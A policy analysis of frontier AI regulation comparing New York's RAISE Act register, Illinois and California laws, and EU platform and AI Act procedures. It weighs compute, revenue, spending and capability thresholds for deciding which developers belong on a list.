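New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned its definitions with California's. The act covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

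The RAISE Act also creates something close to a register. Under the section of the law in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of supervision. The statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
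- its main address and its offices in New York
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5%, and everyone who did in the past five years
- for a publicly traded company, everyone who owns at least 50%
- three people whom officials can contact.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

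This section doesn't require a company to name its models or give its training compute or revenue, although the office that runs the register can ask for more information. The published list could therefore show who has registered but not which model brought them under the law.

The list also will not show whether a missing company is below a threshold or has ignored the law. The state makes no formal decision about who belongs on the list, so a competitor has nothing to challenge in court.

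Registered developers share the office's costs "pro rata", but the law doesn't specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $10 million and only two companies register, one with revenue of $600 million and the other with $60 billion. The smaller company would pay $5 million if they split the bill equally, but only about $99,000 if they split it by revenue. The office can adopt rules to settle this.

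A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day as well as any assessment it owes. The penalty comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million. Failing to notify under the DMA could cost a company of the same size up to 1% of its revenue, or $5 million.

Under the bill text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Attorney General can seek much larger penalties when a large frontier developer fails to "transmit a compliant document". These penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement arguably counts as such a document, though the separate daily penalty could suggest that lawmakers had other documents in mind.

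New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs it. Large developers have until 1 January to register. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a state spokesperson said New York could act against companies that don't register, but wouldn't explain how. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

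Companies still have to decide for themselves whether they belong on the register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises each developer to write a "coverage memorandum" recording how it calculated its compute, which affiliates' revenue it included and what connects its models to New York. The memorandum would be useful evidence in a dispute, but the law doesn't require the company to file one. DIGIT could require filing under its power to add reporting requirements. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

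### Illinois and federal law

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, again including affiliates, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. It also requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. The annual filings start in January 2027, and most other duties begin in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

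The main addition in Illinois's law is a yearly independent audit. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). California's law gives companies no similar period to prepare their safety framework, so a company that qualifies on 1 January needs to have written one beforehand.

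Federal law doesn't appear to have displaced any of the three state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order doesn't override state law without further action by an agency or a court. Members of Congress have also introduced bills to override state AI rules. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed SB 315, complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

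The states have prepared for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois can also accept compliance with federal rules on reducing catastrophic risk and on audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### One developer under all three laws

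A developer with no affiliates that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and had revenue of $300 million last year would be a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large frontier developer in any of them. Its model used twice the compute needed to qualify, but its revenue was only 60% of the amount needed.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
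| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, from 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | No | No | No |
| Publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | No | No | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | No such duty in the law | No | No |
| Have an independent audit every year | No such duty in the law | No such duty in the law | No |

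The basic report covers matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to mention dangerous capabilities. California and New York both prohibit the developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the developer can comply by saying nothing about it.

The incident duty looks more demanding, but the penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers. If this developer hid a critical safety incident, it would break California's and New York's laws without facing the penalties in either. Its employees could still sue in California if it punished them for reporting the incident, and other laws might apply to any harm. The lack of penalties is still a serious weakness, because incident reports matter most when a company would rather not make them.

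### Does the revenue test protect small companies?

The legislative findings in SB 53 say that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A safety framework, regular filings and audits take a larger share of a small company's income than of Google's. Revenue is also easy for a company to calculate.

But a company that can train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is not small in the ordinary sense. If it rents chips at $2 an hour each, and each runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the training run takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. If the stricter duties cost another $3 million a year, that would be 1% of the company's revenue and just over 1% of its training cost, which is a real burden but would hardly decide whether the company survived.

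Revenue is also a poor measure of a company's resources when investors pay for training its models. A start-up could raise $5 billion, train one of the world's most capable models and have no sales. It would escape the stricter duties in all three states. The DMA's alternative test of market value avoids this problem.

New York's original test would have covered the developer in the example. The version Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*). It also covered some models trained through distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*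 (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

Using the same test in all three states lets a company determine with one calculation whether it is a large frontier developer in each. The spending test was also flawed because, as computing becomes cheaper, a company can train an equally dangerous model for less money and fall below the threshold.

The revenue test will probably protect more small companies in future than it does now. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million, which is too expensive for almost every small business. If the price fell to 20 cents, the same run would cost about $11 million, and many more companies could afford it. Without a revenue test, all of them would need a full safety framework and, in Illinois, a yearly audit.

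For now, the revenue test mainly exempts well-funded developers with low sales. It would be reasonable to require a safety framework from every frontier developer while reaching the compute threshold is still so expensive, and to reserve the audits and fees for companies with higher revenue. Penalties for hiding an incident should apply to all frontier developers, regardless of revenue.

None of the three laws lets officials move a particular developer into the stricter tier on the grounds that its model is unusually capable. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

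## Which parts of the platform procedures would keep an AI developer list current?

A list of frontier developers is current if it includes every developer soon after that developer qualifies and removes those that no longer do. The DSA and the DMA keep their lists current through seven procedures: published figures, a duty to notify, presumption with rebuttal, designation below the threshold, challenges by outsiders, timed review and removal. Some would work well for AI. Others are too slow, or rely on numbers that can fall, such as user counts, and so don't suit training compute, which doesn't fall.

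*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, compares AI companies with banks and insurers. The comparison with platforms is this report's inference from the texts of the DSA and DMA and their record since 2023, so it is less authoritative than a published study would be.

### From crossing a threshold to having duties

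One test of the procedures is whether they can keep pace with AI development. Epoch AI scores language models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

For a new developer that crosses a threshold on day 0, the last column of the table shows the time until its duties apply, divided by 49 days, the median time at the top.

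| Law and event on day 0 | Listed | Duties begin | Median leads by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: the six-month average reaches 45 million users | Day 67 to day 496 | Day 189 to day 619 | 4 to 13 |
| DMA: the company has met all the thresholds, with enough users for three years | Day 125 | Day 307 | 6 |
| DMA: the first year with enough users ends | Day 855 | Day 1,037 | 21 |
| AI Act: training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | No deadline | Day 0 | 0 |
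| New York: a company with enough revenue starts training a model above 10^26 operations | No deadline | Day 0 | 0 |
| New York: a frontier developer's revenue for the year passes $500 million | No deadline | The next 1 January | Up to 7 |

The faster DSA case assumes that the provider publishes its figure on day 0 and the Commission takes 67 days, as it did in the first round. In the slower case, the provider publishes six months later and the Commission takes 314 days, as it did with ChatGPT. The DMA rows allow two months for notification and the 64 days that the Commission took to designate ByteDance.

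Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission by day 14. If it has signed the EU's code of practice, it must also finalize its safety framework within four weeks of notifying, so by day 42 at the latest, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. A signatory therefore has a working safety plan within one median lead.

The New York rows apply when the law is in force and the developer trains the model in the state. A developer that trains elsewhere must file before it deploys or operates the model in New York. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets no deadline for the state to add a new filing to its published list.

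The AI laws impose duties faster because they don't require a listing decision first. An AI list would therefore work better as a record of developers that already have duties, with those duties beginning when a developer meets the legal test.

The comparison with Epoch's figures exaggerates the problem, partly because Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Counting only clear changes would make some of the leads longer. Epoch also ranks models rather than companies, and the same companies keep returning to the top. Five of the six longest leads since March 2023 belong to OpenAI models and the sixth to one from Anthropic. Keeping up with the leaders would have required 17 new entries on a list of models, but far fewer on a list of companies.

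### Figures and notifications

The EU's experience with platforms supports requiring AI developers to publish figures. Because OpenAI had to publish its user numbers, anyone could see in October 2025 that ChatGPT search had passed the DSA's threshold, ten months before the Commission acted. Under the AI laws, outsiders get no comparable figure for training compute.

Publishing every six months would be too infrequent for AI, because three or four models could take the lead between two reports. A fixed schedule would also be unnecessary, because a model's training compute, unlike a platform's average user count, changes only when somebody trains the model further. A developer could publish the compute figure when it releases a model and again after a major update. A range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would be enough to show which laws might apply and would reveal less to competitors than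 an exact number.

Developers would still need a common rule on what to count, which the DSA lacked when Zalando published its two user figures. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including the larger "teacher" models used in distillation. It also argues that developers could hide substantial parts of their work if they were allowed to leave out discarded branches of training.

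The duty to notify would also work well for a list of AI developers. Under the DMA, companies report even services they think don't belong on the list, as Apple did with Apple Maps. The AI Act improves on this by requiring developers to notify before the main training run if they expect to cross the threshold.

When a company doesn't notify the regulator, the regulator can't tell whether the company is below the threshold or has failed to report, as the lack of notifications for virtual assistants under the DMA shows. The DSA avoids this problem by making most platforms publish their user numbers, including those far below the threshold. An AI law could similarly ask for a short notice from any developer whose model used, for example, more than a third of the threshold amount of compute. A regulator would then know which developers were close to the threshold and could check their calculations.

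### Rebuttals and designation below the threshold

Presumption with rebuttal has the strongest support from the platform record. About a third of the services that met the DMA's thresholds turned out not to be important gateways, even though the number of users is a fairly direct measure of whether a service is a gateway. Compute is a much less direct measure of danger, so an AI law needs rebuttals at least as much.

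The DMA's deadline of 45 working days would be a useful addition to the AI Act, which sets none. That is nine weeks, longer than the median lead, but the developer would still have its duties while it waited, so a slow answer would cost it money without reducing public protection. The main uncertainty is whether the AI Office could meet such a deadline with dozens of technical cases.

The platform record supports a power to designate below the threshold but counts against the DMA's procedure for using it. The Commission needed the power to list iPadOS, but it was still investigating AWS and Azure after more than a year.

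Epoch's data suggest that AI regulators need such a power, because a model trained with less compute than the threshold can score about as high as a recent leader. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the AI Act's threshold. The model scored 149.7 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, which led the index for 61 days in 2025, scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost seven times as much compute.

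Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", and an error of a few per cent in the estimate for DeepSeek's model would put it above the threshold. The scores could also be several points off. But if these figures are roughly right, DeepSeek matched a recent leader less than nine months later without triggering the EU's presumption.

This doesn't mean the Commission should designate DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 161.3, so DeepSeek's model was well behind the frontier. The AI Act's relative definition may exclude it, but a law based on absolute capabilities might not. Under either approach, a regulator would need to decide within weeks. It could run a shortened investigation and impose a few duties first, much as the DMA allows lighter duties for companies that aren't yet entrenched.

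### Challenges, reviews and removal

Outsiders' challenges have done little so far to keep the platform lists current. Opera's case over Microsoft's Edge browser was still pending 20 months after the Official Journal announced it, and Opera eventually lost. One unsuccessful case can't show whether such challenges would correct wrongful omissions, but at that pace rulings would usually come too late for AI, since the leading model could change a dozen times in 20 months.

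A complaint that the regulator had to answer, with reasons, by a deadline would be more useful. The regulator would have to examine the evidence while the model was new, and the competitor could still go to court afterwards. The AI Act already gives its scientific panel something similar, since the panel can send the Commission an alert about a model. Competing developers and researchers outside the panel have no such formal route.

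The DMA's three-year reviews are another reason not to copy the platform timetable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in three years. A threshold set at half the largest training run would be less than 1% of the largest run by the time a three-year review began.

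California's yearly review is closer to the right interval. The chairs of the EU's code of practice recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also pointed out, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, that nobody in the Commission's AI Office has the job of following developments at the frontier, and they asked for a technical foresight unit to do this. Such a unit could tell the Commission when a threshold had stopped working, so that the review didn't have to wait for its scheduled date.

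The platform experience is least useful for deciding when to remove a listing. Facebook Marketplace and Stripchat came off their lists after their user numbers fell, but the compute used to train a model never falls. A model that passes a simple compute test will therefore always pass it, even if nobody has used it for years.

Listings could instead expire unless the regulator renewed them. That might work for a model that only its developer can run, but not for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't recall the copies, which remain as dangerous as they were on the day of release. Neither platform law has been applied to a listed service that its provider could no longer change or switch off.

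Removing a company is easier. The DSA drops a platform that stays below the threshold for a year, and an AI list could adapt this rule by dropping a developer that goes a full year without training or offering a qualifying model. New York requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, so the state could remove companies that have left the business from its register at renewal, though the law doesn't explicitly require this.

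### Where the comparison with platforms is weakest

Outsiders can check user numbers more easily than training compute. Companies such as Similarweb estimate web traffic, whereas a training run takes place inside a data centre. But a frontier training run needs a very large cluster of chips, which somebody has to build, power and often rent out. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could track those resources to see which companies were scaling up training.

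Cloud providers could supply a second source. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports from providers hosting clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast internal networks. At half capacity, a cluster of that speed would take about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations. A regulator that knew who had rented such a cluster, and for how long, could check whether a developer's compute figure was plausible. User counts can also be hard to check, as the dispute over Pornhub's missing 12 million users showed.

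But Caputo also sees increasing evidence that developers are moving away from ever larger pretraining runs (the first and traditionally longest stage of training) as the way to improve models. If they can make a model more capable by other means, a regulator could have an accurate compute figure and still overlook a dangerous model, and cloud records would do little to prevent that.

Harm can also come before release. A developer can lose control of an unreleased model or use it internally in dangerous ways, whereas a platform can't spread illegal goods until it has users. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began in a test environment. A count of users should therefore not be the only trigger for listing AI developers. This objection is much weaker against the other platform procedures, because a law can attach them to an earlier event. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers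 a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the company's safety framework must deal with risks from internal use.

As costs fall, more companies will cross any fixed compute threshold, whereas the number of platforms with 45 million users changes slowly. A second condition can slow the list's growth, as the $500 million revenue test does in the American laws, but that test misses start-ups with ample funding and little revenue. A regulator can also let the presumption cover more developers, ask most of them only for a notification, and reserve the full duties for those that fail to rebut it. Reviewing the rebuttals would take up the regulator's time.

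Models replace one another too quickly for a list to keep up if each new model needed approval before the duties began. That speed matters much less if the list names something that lasts longer, as the DSA's entry for ChatGPT does. An entry for OpenAI would also cover models that never become part of ChatGPT.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to large AI developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. They suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The sum is only an example. They expect a trigger like this to cover few companies, and count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

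Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because they keep changing their models and the systems built around them. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it changes little after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe one dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

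Rules for individual models could also miss dangers that have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if one can act autonomously and the other can explain how to make biological weapons.

Regulating companies avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which caused the AI Accountability Lab a lot of trouble when it counted training summaries. A company could report at regular intervals on the capabilities it had found in any of its systems, and separately before any decision likely to add a major capability, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

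New York's law has moved partly in this direction. Its register names companies, but a developer must publish a report whenever it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The New York State Senate's text says a large developer's own framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. This is flexible, but it lets the developer help decide when it must report.

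A company could split its spending between subsidiaries to stay under a threshold. Three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million would all be under a $1 billion threshold, although together they spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements, including tests of common control in banking. The DMA's ban on splitting services and the affiliate rule in the American laws support their argument.

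The objection that a spending trigger would miss dangerous models from smaller developers is harder to answer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. A capability that only the biggest spenders have in January could therefore appear in a downloadable model in May, perhaps from a company below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread like this. They argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks, but admit they have no very good answer for the developers that trail those companies.

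The spending test has other problems that they say less about. Their draft definition covers research aimed at abilities comparable to typical human reasoning, so a company like Google would have to decide which of its many AI projects count. That could be as hard as deciding which computations count as training. The threshold would also need updating, though probably less often than a compute threshold. A research budget that doubled every year would go from $250 million to $1 billion in two years.

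Even so, spending is a better test of resources than revenue, which the state laws use. A spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with no sales as soon as they planned to spend the money.

### In defence of compute thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument against compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a system can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved mainly because it was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its performance also increased with the compute it used when answering, known as inference compute. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

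*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every regime it compares bases its obligations on training compute rather than inference compute. It cites research on four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more inference compute than would normally be efficient. The EU's voluntary code does mention inference compute as one possible trigger for extra checks on models that already have systemic-risk status.

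Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a poor measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "a very imperfect proxy" but recommends it as an initial filter because it is relatively easy to measure. Crossing the threshold should lead to closer examination and some precautions, but the decision about whether a model is too dangerous to release shouldn't depend on compute.

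That defence fits the AI Act's rebuttable presumption reasonably well. It is less convincing for the American laws, which allow neither rebuttal nor designation below the threshold, so the filter is in effect the final test.

Some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objections are weaker now than when they wrote in July 2025. They warned that states might measure compute differently and create a confusing patchwork, but New York and Illinois copied California's definition. They asked whether the compute used to generate synthetic data should count, and the Commission's guidelines now settle that for the EU. Their objection about inference compute remains, and Epoch's estimates strengthen it. If the speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, the best model in the world in August 2025 was below the threshold that all three states now use.

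### What should trigger an entry?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure. Each of the five main candidate thresholds reflects a different compromise.

| Trigger | Can the developer know before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What happens over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from its plans | Only by estimating | More developers cross it, and efficient ones stay below |
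| Capability | No, it can only forecast | Yes, once the model is public | Models outgrow fixed tests, but a relative test moves with the frontier |
| Users | No | Partly | It changes slowly |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Mainly for publicly traded companies | Inflation lowers it, and start-ups without sales stay below |
| Research spending | Yes, from its budget | Rarely, if it covers only AI | Budgets outgrow it, and cheap developers stay below |

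Capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of benchmarks. It cites a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model must outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

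Epoch's scores show how the Forum's definition might work. In late April 2026, the best model that had been out for a year was OpenAI's o3, with a score of 147.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7, so it would have counted as a frontier model despite being below the EU's compute threshold. The standard would then have risen without a review or a vote as newer models reached one year since release. But measurement error could reverse the order of two scores this close, so a regulator would need a rule for close cases.

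A capability trigger could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding one brought extra duties, a developer would have a reason not to test for it or not to disclose the result. Using general benchmarks reduces this problem, because companies want high scores for marketing. But these benchmarks provide less information about specific dangers, such as help with making weapons.

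The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks and update the definition over time. This could prevent state definitions from diverging, and specialists would make the updates. However, developers might be unable to predict whether a model would qualify, and if the specialists consulted mainly the industry, the definition could come to reflect its interests.

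An AI list should probably name companies, because a company lasts longer than its models and can have duties before it releases anything. The law can still use a model's compute to decide which companies to list, as New York does together with revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such combinations a sensible intermediate step.

Listing services would still be useful for harms that depend on how many people use a product. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could one day also join the DMA list, if OpenAI meets the thresholds. But neither platform list would include a model that OpenAI used only inside the company.

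### Would a register of models help?

The argument for a register is that officials and courts can't apply rules to a model if they don't know it exists or who is responsible for it. States register companies and cars for similar reasons. Registration doesn't have to include judging whether a model is safe, so an official could add an entry in a day, while designation under the platform laws takes months.

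A small office could manage the number of entries. Epoch's index covers 168 models released since January 2023, or about four a month. The index omits many models and includes some that would be below any sensible threshold, but the office could keep a register several times that size. Examining each model would take far more people.

A register of models would need a rule for what counts as a new model, the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid. A strict rule would fill the register with minor updates, while a loose one would let a developer change a model greatly without adding an entry. Registering a model before training could also reveal a secret project to competitors. These problems are less serious if the register lists companies and keeps a dated log of each company's released models, based on the reports New York already requires developers to publish.

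Non-compliance is a bigger worry, because a developer that wants to avoid regulation won't register. New York's daily penalty is too small to change that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the latest AI chips conditional on taking part in the regulation, which would be a much stronger incentive. Chip sellers and cloud providers would then have to check a customer's status before supplying it.

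That would probably find developers that no fine would reach, but it would turn the register into a licence. A mistake by the regulator could stop a company's work, so the company would need a fast and fair appeal. The long court cases over the platform lists suggest that such appeals are difficult to provide. The scheme would also depend on cooperation between countries that make and sell chips, and a developer that trained efficiently on older chips could still stay outside it.
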